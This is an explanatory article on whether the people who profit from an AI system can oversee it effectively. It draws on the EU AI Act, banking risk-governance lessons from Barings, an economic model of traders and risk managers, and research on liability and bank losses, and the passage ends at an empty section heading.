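# Can the person who profits from an AI system also oversee it effectively?

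## What an AI overseer does and where profit enters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving a person the job of detecting an AI system's faults and the power to correct, limit or stop it. Lawmakers and companies rely on it where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine, hiring and credit. The overseer often also owns or runs the business that earns money from the system. This creates a conflict of interest between the overseer's own gain and the judgement the job requires. Some people think an overseer must have no share in the profit. Others think the owner oversees best because they have the most to lose from a failure, and others trust only people outside the firm.

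A firm that makes small loans to households might buy an AI system that reads each application and approves or refuses it. The company that built the system is its developer, and the lending firm, which uses it in its own business, is the deployer. The head of the lending firm must approve the system before it goes live and can halt it afterwards. If the firm earns a €200 fee on each loan and the system approves 1,000 loans a month, halting it for a week to look into a complaint would cost the firm close to €50,000 in fees. It would also reduce the head's own income if she earns more with every loan. The harm that a halt might prevent arrives later, and part of it falls on people outside the firm. A borrower who could never afford the loan falls behind months after signing, and an applicant whom the system wrongly refused may never learn why.

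### Three tasks under one name

Oversight at this lender includes at least three jobs. Someone watches the system in use, reading a sample of its decisions and overriding the bad ones. Someone decides whether to release the system and, later, whether to keep it running. Someone also sets the rules for both jobs, such as how many decisions a reviewer must check each week or what rate of missed repayments triggers a halt.

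Researchers and lawyers divide the work of oversight in similar but not identical ways. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides the system's reading of one scan, a governance committee restricts the system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails. Lawyers often use older terms from the 2019 European ethics guidelines, which In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* explains. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the process as it runs, and a human "in command" decides whether and how to use the system at all. In the commentary's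 example of a human in command, a system sets pay rises and the overseer checks only that the results as a whole keep to a defined level of parity. One person can fill several of these roles, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and the head of a lending firm with five employees may fill all of them.

Profit affects each task differently. When the head reviews single decisions, her incentive depends on the type of error. She has a reason to look for wrongful refusals, because they lose the firm a fee, but also a reason to let wrongful approvals pass, because they earn one, at least where the firm sells its loans on and somebody else bears the losses. Employees with no share in the firm can feel the same pressure. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the incentives that undermine oversight.

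The release decision puts more money at stake, and all at once. By then the firm has paid for the system and perhaps let its loan officers go, and it loses fees with every further month of testing. The head also has the least evidence then, because the firm has not yet used the system on its own applicants.

Profit's influence is hardest to see when people set the rules, because a lenient threshold can pass for a technical choice. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, all from organisations that use AI in their core business. A senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, teams trade a model's bias off against its profit, usually by choosing which facts about a customer the model may use. The team presents the options to senior leaders, who choose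 mainly by their financial targets. Nobody in this account hides a fault or ignores an alarm. A reviewer who later compared the system with its approved design would find that they match, because the leaders had already decided how much bias to accept.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

How much damage a profit motive does depends on what good oversight needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to answer that. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what a person must have in order to reduce it reliably. Their answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

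- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

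The head of the lending firm has considerable causal power, because when she orders a halt, the system halts. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A junior analyst whose warnings nobody reads has only a pseudo-option. Halting the system is expensive, but on this account an unattractive option is still a real one. The head's pay also has little to do with self-control, which fails when overseers are exhausted or their work is so dull that their attention drifts. An owner who reviews loan decisions at the end of a twelve-hour day may lack self-control whatever she earns.

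Fitting intentions is the condition that the profit motive directly threatens. Sterz and colleagues say conflicting interests are one way to fail it, and give the example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness in an AI hiring tool. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. The manager gains nothing personally from either choice, whereas the head of the lending firm makes money from one of hers. The condition still allows an overseer to care about money, provided she treats risk as a reason to act and weighs it properly against other interests. Sterz and colleagues also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree. An owner who wants profit and also dreads bad loans may meet the standard. The dispute is over how often, and how much, the desire for profit weakens the concern about bad loans.

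Profit can also damage epistemic access through motivated inattention. The head is entitled to see every file in the firm, but she can leave the arrears report unread, or never ask for a breakdown of refusals by district. Sterz and colleagues don't make this link, since they connect role conflicts only with intentions. But they do count motivation among the things that keep an overseer informed, which suggests that someone who would rather not find a fault will look less hard for one. Experiments are needed to test whether people with money at stake behave this way.

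According to Sterz and colleagues, three of the four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are together enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens. An owner who meets those three but lacks the right intentions can therefore be fully to blame for a harm without having been an effective overseer. The prospect of blame may improve the owner's intentions, and Sterz and colleagues list accountability among the factors that can help. But accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who must file a report after each override may stop overriding for fear of having no good explanation.

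Overseers are also prone to automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) defines as the human tendency to rely too heavily on the outputs of AI systems. It is most likely when a system usually works well, because it then makes sense to attend to other things, and a long run without mishap can lead to what psychologists have called "learned carelessness". A salaried reviewer with no stake in the firm is prone to it too, so removing the profit motive would not eliminate it. At the lender, automation bias and the profit motive reinforce each other whenever the system recommends approval, because accepting the recommendation is both easy and profitable.

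### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, and places duties on both developers, whom it calls providers, and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental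 rights.

Of the four conditions, these provisions address power and knowledge but barely address motive. Sterz and colleagues found little in the text that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, though they add that the Act's heavy penalties give firms a strong incentive to comply. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, had noticed the same imbalance in the draft. He argued that overseers can fail because they lack competence or because they are "harmfully incentivised", and that the draft focused on competence.

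Neither article sets a general requirement that overseers be independent of the commercial operation in their pay, job security and reporting line. The closest provision covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, but both may work for the unit that profits from the system. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so the head of the lending firm may appoint herself as overseer. EU data protection law is stricter, as it bars a firm from giving its data protection officer tasks that conflict with the role.

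Even the basic duty is loosely worded. In Principle observes that Article 26, read literally, specifies who should carry out oversight but does not order deployers to carry it out. The commentary concludes that the duty still exists, because deployers must follow the developer's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. Practice may be looser still. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms that need to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

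None of this binds the lender yet. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act, and the duties for such uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that launches its system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to comply with Articles 14 and 26.

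Some people who work with AI have noticed this gap in the legal text. One of the 15 professionals in the study by McCormack and colleagues said that the humans in the loop should have no incentive to choose profit, and that a shareholder cannot decide without bias between profit and ethics. Two called for mandatory oversight roles in companies. Participants also called for an AI counterpart to the data protection officer and asked why the Act had not created one. Six described a conflict between fairness and profitability. Some had found bias in a system but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed such concerns before. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and only one person made the remark about shareholders, so the study tells us little about how common the worry is.

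### Why the evidence comes from banks

Banks faced this problem long before AI, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them. The "three lines" model divides a firm into the people who run the business, the people who check its risks, and the internal auditors who check both. At a large lender, the managers who use the AI system to make loans would be the first line, and a separate risk department would be the second. When the head of a small firm oversees her own system, she is both the first and second lines.

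The chief risk officer, or CRO, leads the second line. The CRO measures and limits risk across the whole bank, and may have to tell colleagues to give up business that looks profitable. How freely a CRO can do that depends on the reporting line, meaning the person or body the CRO answers to. That person or body usually sets the CRO's pay and can dismiss them. A CRO who answers to the chief executive therefore depends on someone whose own rewards may rise with the bank's lending, while one who answers to the board's risk committee depends on directors whose job is to supervise the chief executive.

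Most of the evidence comes from finance. Loans bring in income early and losses late, and the firm with the AI system likewise sees gains before harms. Banks have given their risk officers very different amounts of power, and they publish their accounts, pay and board membership. Many also have publicly traded shares, so researchers can use daily prices to measure how badly a bank does on its worst days. Researchers can therefore compare banks with strong and weak risk officers before and after a large shock such as the 2008 crisis. They can't yet make similar comparisons among firms that build or use AI, because the role of AI overseer is new and few firms disclose who holds it, how they are paid or what they have stopped.

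Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a financial institution that is subject to internal-governance rules in financial services law fulfils its duty to monitor a high-risk AI system by complying with those rules. If a bank uses AI to make lending decisions, the arrangements that govern its risk officers will also count as its monitoring of that system.

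## The case for separating oversight from profit

Supporters of separation want firms to give oversight to someone whose pay and prospects do not depend on the system's earnings. Banks adopted a version of this view partly after disasters such as the February 1995 collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old.

### Barings Bank

Nick Leeson joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as its general manager and head trader. Barings had authorised him to profit from small price gaps between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other. This trading, called arbitrage, carries little risk because a gain on one exchange offsets a loss on the other. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and lost. His accumulated loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and reached £827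 million when Barings collapsed, according to the British Chancellor's statement to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995).

Leeson could hide losses on this scale because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official inquiry, describes how he altered the number and details of his trades and moved the losses into secret accounts. Managers in London therefore saw large profits, and at one point believed his arbitrage produced over 60% of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue. They also sent him money without checking his requests against his trading positions. They thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients, who had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

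Six months before Barings collapsed, its internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands and recommended that he give up responsibility for the back office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995). His managers did not act on the advice, but the auditors had also weakened it themselves. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* reported that they worried a competitor might hire Leeson and the Singapore profits would then shrink. Because the back office lacked experienced staff, they accepted that he would stay active in both offices. Leeson's profits affected the auditors' advice even though they had no part in his trading.

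Nearly everyone who might have stopped Leeson also gained from those profits. *Barings brought down by old-style approach* (Davis, 1995) reports that the bank paid out half its profits each year as bonuses. For 1994, Barings reported a profit of £204.8 million before bonuses and tax, which implied a bonus pool of about £102 million. With Leeson's losses included, the profit would have been £19.8 million and the pool about £10 million. Leeson expected a bonus of £450,000, up from £130,000 the year before. The Independent reported that the bank's global head of derivatives, who had some responsibility for him, had received £300,000 in 1993. According to the newspaper's account of a later tribunal, the deputy chairman promised her another £500,000 13 hours before news of the disaster broke. In *Why Barings was doomed*, a Barings salesman told Euromoney that colleagues left Leeson alone "because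 he was doubling everyone's bonuses".

An overseer without a share in the pool would have had less to lose by asking how a nearly riskless trade could earn so much. There was also time to ask. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reported that inspectors appointed by Singapore's government concluded Barings could probably have averted collapse by acting any time before February 1995. At the end of January, the losses were still only a quarter of their final size.

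However, Barings did have separate overseers. Its external auditor in Singapore judged the controls there satisfactory, and a credit committee in London never formally reviewed the supposed loans to clients. Their separation did not help, because they relied on Leeson's records or did not look at them. Davis also points out that Barings had no influential outside owners, because a charitable foundation held most of the shares, so the case could equally be an argument for stronger owners. Barings still shows how one person who controls both an activity and its records can keep everyone else ignorant, though a single failed bank can't show how often a dual role leads to disaster. An AI product team has similar control if it runs the only tests of its own system and keeps the only log of complaints.

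### The rules on separation

The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), drew five lessons for managers. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's summary, two were that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any control system and that every business activity needs independent risk management. According to the École de Paris du management, banks also created a "middle office" inside the trading room to check traders more directly.

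The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, has since written both lessons into its guidance. It published a general framework for banks' internal controls in 1998, and its current principles appear in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). Its warnings about segregation of duties extend beyond traders who keep their own books to anyone who, without proper controls, both approves and makes a payment, or both assesses the documents for a loan and monitors the borrower afterwards. The head of a lending firm who approves an AI system and then monitors it is in much the same position as that loan officer.

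The principles on risk management are stricter. Risk managers should be independent of the business units and take no part in generating revenue. The chief risk officer (CRO) should not run a business line or hold a second senior post, such as finance director, a practice the Committee calls "dual hatting". The CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and be able to meet them without executives present. Only the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal and pay. If a bank removes its CRO, it should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The bank should set the pay of all risk staff independently of the business they oversee, and judge them mainly on their own objectives.

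The Committee also deals with conflicts of interest that involve no money. Some banks rotate staff between business and risk roles, which helps each side understand the other, but a risk manager should not oversee work she once ran. Some chief risk officers (CROs) sit on the committee that approves loans. A CRO who has voted for a loan may find it awkward to criticise it a year later, so some banks give the CRO only a veto. An AI overseer who signs off a release would face the same awkwardness when complaints arrive.

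These principles are guidance that national authorities apply as they see fit. The Committee tolerates dual roles in small banks when they are unavoidable and the roles are compatible. The principles reflect supervisors' experience, and data would be needed to establish whether banks with independent risk officers lose less.

### A model of the trader and the risk manager

Leeson deceived his employer, but the argument for separation also applies to people who break no rules. Stulz (2014), in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks*, gives the example of a trader who in effect sells insurance against a rare event for less than it is worth. If the event happens, he gets no bonus, but he expected none then anyway. If it does not happen, his bonus is larger. On average, the trade loses money for the bank but makes money for him, because he shares in the gains and his liability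 for losses is limited.

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, modelled a trading floor to find out when an independent risk manager improves the choices of such a trader. The trader picks one of two assets. Each asset pays off in one state of the world and fails in the other, and at the outset the two states are equally likely. The assets are worth the same on average, but the risky one gains more when it succeeds and loses more when it fails. Events then unfold in four steps:

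1. Both people see a signal, such as a piece of market research, about which asset will pay off. It is right more than half the time.
2. The trader picks an asset.
3. The risk manager learns the cost of capital, meaning roughly what the bank gives up by committing funds to this trade instead of another. He then approves the trade or refuses it.
4. If he has approved it, the asset succeeds or fails.

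The trader earns more when the risky asset succeeds than when the safe one does, and she earns nothing when either fails. The manager also earns a reward only if the asset succeeds, and he bears the cost of capital whenever he approves. If he refuses, both get nothing. When the signal favours the risky asset, the trader's interest and the evidence agree. They can conflict only when the signal favours the safe asset, and Landier and colleagues show that she then follows it if

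p × F(p × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − p) × F((1 − p) × h₁) × g₁

Here p is the probability that the signal is right, g₁ and g₂ are the trader's rewards if the risky and the safe asset succeed, and h₁ and h₂ are the manager's. F(x) is the probability that the cost of capital is below x. The left side is the trader's expected reward from the safe asset, which is the chance that it succeeds, times the chance that the manager approves it, times her reward if it succeeds. The right side is the same calculation for the risky asset. The manager approves an asset only if his expected reward exceeds the cost of capital, so he is more likely to approve one that will probably succeed.

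The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the signal is right 60% of the time and favours the safe asset, which gains €1 million or loses €800,000. The risky asset gains €2 million or loses €1.8 million. Before the cost of capital, the bank can expect to make €280,000 on the safe asset and lose €280,000 on the risky one. The trader receives 10% of any gain, so she can expect €60,000 from the safe asset (60% of €100,000) and €80,000 from the risky one (40% of €200,000). If she decides alone, she picks the risky one. She would follow the signal only if a gain on the risky asset paid her less than 1.5 times as much as a gain on the safe one, but it pays her twice as much.

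Suppose the trader now needs approval from a risk manager, whose cost of approving is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and who earns a flat reward of 1 whichever asset succeeds. He approves the safe asset 60% of the time and the risky one, which goes against the signal, 40% of the time. The trader's expected reward falls to €36,000 for the safe asset and €32,000 for the risky one, so she picks the safe one. The limit rises from 1.5 to 2.25. The manager improves her decision before he refuses anything, because she considers his likely answer when she chooses.

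The result changes if the manager's rewards are in the same proportions as hers, say 0.5 for the safe asset and 1 for the risky one. He now approves the safe asset only 30% of the time, and still approves the risky one 40% of the time. She can expect €18,000 from the safe asset and €32,000 from the risky one, so she goes back to the risky one. The limit is 1.5 again, as if she had no overseer. The manager's refusals do not improve her choice, because he too stands to gain more from the risky asset, though he would look vigilant in the bank's records for refusing six out of ten risky trades.

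An overseer with a large enough stake can even do harm. If the trader earns 1.2 times as much from the risky asset, she would follow the evidence on her own. Under a manager who earns twice as much from the risky asset, the limit above which she stops following the evidence drops to 1.125, so she switches to the risky asset because he is more likely to approve it.

### How independence fails

Landier and colleagues, writing after the 2008 crisis, wanted to explain why so many independent managers had failed. One cause is the trader's bonus. If she earned €250,000 instead of €200,000 when the risky asset succeeded, her ratio would be 2.5, above the limit of 2.25, and she would choose it even though the manager was as independent as before. The bank can produce the same effect without changing her contract by letting her trade riskier assets. An asset that gains €2.5 million or loses €2.3 million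 has the same average value as the original one, but her 10% share of a success rises to €250,000.

Weak information also undermines the manager, who can only respond to the evidence he has. In the worked example, the limit for a trader on her own equals the odds that the signal is right, and a manager with a flat reward squares it:

| How often the signal is right | No risk manager | Manager with a flat reward | Manager with the trader's proportions |
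|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 5.44 | 2.33 |

If the signal were no better than a coin toss, the manager would add nothing. His independence is therefore worth most at a bank with good evidence about its risks, and a bank cannot make up for poor evidence by appointing a more independent manager.

As a partial remedy, Landier and colleagues suggest charging more capital for an asset that goes against the signal. In the worked example, an extra cost of 0.1 would raise the limit from 2.25 to 3 for the manager with a flat reward. A large enough charge always makes the trader follow the evidence. They note that the Swiss bank UBS did the opposite before its crisis losses, passing its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for what each unit did. The remedy works less well when information is poor, or when a bank bases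 its charge on market prices that understate the risk.

The trader may also reward the manager for being lenient, for instance by helping him get a well-paid job in the front office, where the traders work. Suppose that success with the safe asset is worth 1 to each of them and success with the risky one is worth 2.1 to her. Without side payments she would pick the safe asset, since 2.1 is below the limit of 2.25. If she can offer the manager 0.22 for approving the risky asset, the chance that he approves it rises from 40% to 62%, and the risky asset becomes the better choice for her even after the payment. Such payments lower the limit to 2.

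Landier and colleagues point to the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €5 billion in 2008 on the unauthorised bets of Jérôme Kerviel. He had once worked in the back office, and the bank's inquiry mentioned collusion by a middle-office employee. Landier and colleagues do not claim that anyone promised this employee a job, so the case shows that control staff can collude and can move into trading, but not that the prospect of a move led to the collusion. They also show that collusion becomes more likely as the gap between the trader's and the manager's possible gains widens. This is a problem for supporters of separation, because a modest flat reward makes the manager independent but also easier to win over. The Basel Committee's guidance on rotation bars a risk manager from overseeing work that she used to run, but does not address one who hopes to join the business later.

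### From the trading floor to an AI system

At a large lender, the head of the AI product corresponds to the trader, the overseer to the risk manager, and the test results they both see before release to the signal. Suppose the product head can propose a version that decides every application by itself or one that refers doubtful cases to a loan officer. The automatic version earns more if it works and does more damage if it fails, and a pilot suggests that it makes too many mistakes. If the product head's bonus grows with the number of loans, she may propose it anyway. She is less likely to do so if the overseer can refuse and earns no more from the automatic version than from the cautious one. If she oversees the system herself, she lacks that check, like the trader who decides alone.

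The comparison is weakest for harm to people outside the firm. The manager in the model refuses trades because approving them uses capital that the bank could invest elsewhere, and the bank bears the loss if a trade fails. An AI system can succeed for the lender while wrongly refusing thousands of applicants, and in the model that would be a success. The model therefore supports independent oversight mainly as a way to protect a firm from its own staff. To also protect outsiders, the lender would have to make harm to applicants count against approval, for example by lowering the overseer's reward when a later audit finds wrongful refusals.

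The model also does not support having an overseer with no stake. The manager's "flat" reward is the same for both assets, but he receives it only if the asset he approved succeeds. If he received it after failures too, he would approve both assets equally often and the limit would fall back to 1.5. If he earned a fixed salary whatever he decided, approval would bring him only costs and he would refuse everything. Real overseers on fixed salaries also care about their reputation and the quality of their work, which the model leaves out. Still, the model suggests rewarding an overseer when approved systems work well, and keeping the reward the same however much those systems earn.

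In the model, both people also see the same signal and read it correctly, but the managers at Barings saw records that Leeson had falsified. An AI product team can mislead an overseer without fraud by choosing which tests to run and which results to pass on. The two parts of the banks' answer therefore depend on each other. An overseer with the right incentives still needs evidence that the product team does not control, and that evidence does little if the overseer would rather not act on it.

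Separation has drawbacks that Landier and colleagues mostly leave out of their model. They assume that the two assets are equally valuable before the signal arrives, but an ambitious AI system may be better on average than a cautious one, for borrowers as well as for the lender. Stulz warns that risk managers who become "policemen" can block valuable projects, and that colleagues then see them as an obstacle and the bank gets worse at keeping its risk at the right level. Similarly, an AI overseer whom the product team avoids may hear about faults late. The argument for separation also depends on the trader's limited liability, and an owner who pays for failures with her own money would judge the risky asset differently.

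## The case for letting the owner oversee

People who want the owner to oversee an AI system think that someone who loses money when it fails will look for failures harder than anyone on a salary. Adam Smith made a similar argument in 1776, when he doubted that company directors would watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" they gave their own. The head of the lending firm, for example, has put her savings into it. If the system approves borrowers who can't repay, she loses money, and if it turns away good customers, they go to a competitor and tell their neighbours. A salaried overseer might keep his job through several bad years.

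The owner also knows things that a detached officer would take months to learn. Suppose she has lent in the same town for 20 years, and the system starts to refuse loans to workers at a cannery that closes every winter. She recognises the mistake from a few files, because she knows these workers always catch up on their payments in spring. An officer in a separate department would see only a refusal rate within its normal range.

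The owner can also act on what she knows. The internal auditors at Barings could only recommend that Leeson give up the back office, while an owner-manager who reached the same conclusion could have taken it away from him the same day.

Supporters of owner oversight also doubt the detached officer's motives. People blame him if a system he approved goes wrong but rarely thank him for one that works, so he has a reason to refuse anything doubtful. The owner has a reason to tell good systems from bad ones, because she gains from the good and loses from the bad.

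This argument assumes that the owner bears the losses. Some owners have all their wealth in the firm, while others run it mostly with investors' money.

### How much of the loss she must bear

In the model by Landier and colleagues, the trader shares in gains and pays nothing when a trade fails. In the extension below, she also pays for failures. Neither the extension nor its numbers come from their paper.

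As before, the evidence favours the safe asset and is right 60% of the time, so the risky asset succeeds only 40% of the time. The safe asset gains €1 million or loses €500,000, and the risky one gains €2 million or loses €1.5 million. With no evidence either way, each would be worth €250,000 on average. The decision-maker works alone, keeps all the gains and bears a share s of the losses. Her expected rewards, in millions of euros, are:

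Safe asset: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × s = 0.6 − 0.2s

Risky asset: 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1.5 × s = 0.8 − 0.9s

She picks the safe asset if 0.6 − 0.2s is greater than 0.8 − 0.9s, which is true when s is greater than about 29%. If she bears no losses, she expects to gain €800,000 from the risky asset and €600,000 from the safe one, so she ignores the evidence. If she bears all of them, she expects to lose €100,000 on the risky asset and gain €400,000 on the safe one.

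This result favours owner oversight. A person can bear less than a third of the losses and still make the right choice without a risk manager. But the share she must bear depends on how reliable the evidence is. If the evidence were right only 55% of the time, she would have to bear about 58% of the losses.

In this model, the size of a manager's stake doesn't affect her choice. A manager who receives 1% of the gains and pays 1% of the losses ranks the two assets as a sole owner does, because her expected reward from each is a hundredth of the owner's. Her choice improves only if her share of the losses rises relative to her share of the gains.

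However, "the losses" must include everyone's losses from a failure, including those of wrongly refused applicants and borrowers who end up in debt. If the owner never compensates these people, she bears none of their losses. Suppose the firm bears 20% of the total loss and strangers bear the rest. A sole owner who pays all of the firm's loss then bears only 20% of the total. She sincerely believes that all her money is at stake, but she expects €620,000 from the risky system and €560,000 from the safe one, so she picks the risky one.

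The owner's share of the losses may also differ between the two systems. Suppose a failure of either system costs the firm €500,000, but a failure of the risky one also does €1 million of harm to outsiders. The owner then bears all of the loss from the safe system and a third of the loss from the risky one. Both shares are above 29%, yet she picks the risky system because she expects to make €500,000 from it and only €400,000 from the safe one. She would follow the evidence only if she bore more than 44% of the risky system's losses. Laws that make firms compensate the people they harm would raise her share, but only when victims find out about the harm.

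### Bankers with more or less to lose

The model predicts that people take fewer bad risks when they bear more of the losses. Testing this requires people whose exposure to losses differs for reasons unrelated to their character. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found such a group among New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. Shareholders in America's national banks could then lose more than the price of their shares, because the creditors of a failed bank could demand a further sum from them, up to the shares' face value. How much a banker stood to lose therefore depended on what the creditors could seize from him.

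How much a banker could lose depended on when he married. Under the older law, much of what a wife owned passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. New marital property laws protected the wife's assets, but only if the couple married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in neighbouring towns could therefore gain equally if their banks did well, while one had much less to lose if his bank failed.

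Koudijs and colleagues found that bankers with less liability ran riskier banks. Banks whose managers had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger, but the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which age alone would not easily explain.

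The less liable bankers, who had less of their own wealth to protect, also took longer to recognise losses from bad loans in their accounts. This delay bears directly on oversight.

The financial crisis of 2008 seems to suggest the opposite. Economists have long recommended paying managers in shares so that they lose when the owners lose. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested whether American banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more at stake. They studied 95 banks, with median assets of $15.5 billion, and measured each chief executive's shares and options at the end of 2006. The median stake was worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

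Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how many dollars the chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. A stake nearly five times as large (one standard deviation) was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the bank's size, valuation and 2006 returns. It was also associated with a return on equity 10.5 percentage points lower. The result held when they left out the investment banks, so it is not explained by Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, whose chief executives each held around $1 billion.

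The evidence was weaker when a chief's stake was measured as the percentage of the bank they owned. Larger stakes still went with lower share returns, but the link was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that larger stakes did not help than that they did harm.

The chief executives also seem not to have foreseen the crisis. By the end of 2008, they had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of their shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged their holdings. They think the executives took risks that looked good for both shareholders and themselves but turned out badly.

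Two differences help reconcile these findings. The marriage laws reduced what a banker could lose without changing what he could gain. A larger shareholding increases both, which in the model does not change his decisions. Bankers also had no choice about whether the laws applied to them, while chief executives choose how many shares to keep. A chief executive who is too optimistic about his bank may keep more shares and also lend more boldly, in which case his stake did not cause the losses.

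A shareholder's losses also stop when the shares are worthless. Tangible equity, the shareholders' cushion against losses, averaged 6.7% of tangible assets at these banks. If a bank's assets had lost a tenth of their value, shareholders would have borne about two-thirds of the loss, and lenders, depositors or taxpayers the rest. In the extension, bearing that share would be enough to make a sensible chief follow the evidence. These chiefs apparently misread the evidence, and liability is less effective against honest mistakes than against knowing gambles. The owner of an AI system that fails in an unfamiliar way may make the same kind of mistake, however much she has at stake.

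### Making one manager answerable

The head of lending at a large bank owns little of it, so she loses little money directly if an AI system fails, but the law can give her something else to lose. Since March 2016, the UK's Senior Managers regime has required banks to name the people responsible for the main parts of their business. The UK later extended it to insurers and most other regulated financial firms. A senior manager needs a regulator's approval, and the bank must file a statement of her responsibilities. Two regulators run the regime: the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

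If a bank breaks a rule, a regulator can fine or ban the manager who was responsible for that part of the business, but only if the regulator shows that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

The head of lending may therefore earn a bonus from an AI system and also be personally liable for it. Large banks must also name a chief risk officer, so they have separate oversight in addition to personal liability.

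To apply the extension above to a personal penalty, suppose the head of lending is paid like the trader in the earlier example, so that she expects €60,000 from the safe system and €80,000 from the risky one. A fine of more than €100,000 after every failure would make her choose the safe system. If the regulator fined her for a failure only when she had gone against the evidence, about €33,000 would be enough, because she would pay no fine if the safe system failed. The test of reasonable steps therefore makes a small penalty more effective. But if the regulator caught only one such failure in 20, this smaller fine would have to rise to about €670,000.

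Fines have been rare, and sometimes small. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Britain's two financial regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, less than 0.2% of the bank's fine, because he had not made sure that the bank's supplier was ready to run the new system. A lender that accepts an AI developer's assurances without checking them could fail in the same way. A public finding like the one against Abarca can also end a career in finance, which may worry managers more than the money.

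There is little evidence on whether the regime works. When the PRA reviewed it in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, and the improvement may only be that managers keep better records of their decisions. The survey can't show whether banks now lose less money or treat customers better.

In July 2025 the government nevertheless proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms, partly by reducing the number of posts that need approval in advance. The regulators proposed smaller changes, such as giving firms more time to seek approval when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. These proposals kept senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps.

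### The 2026 argument for self-policing

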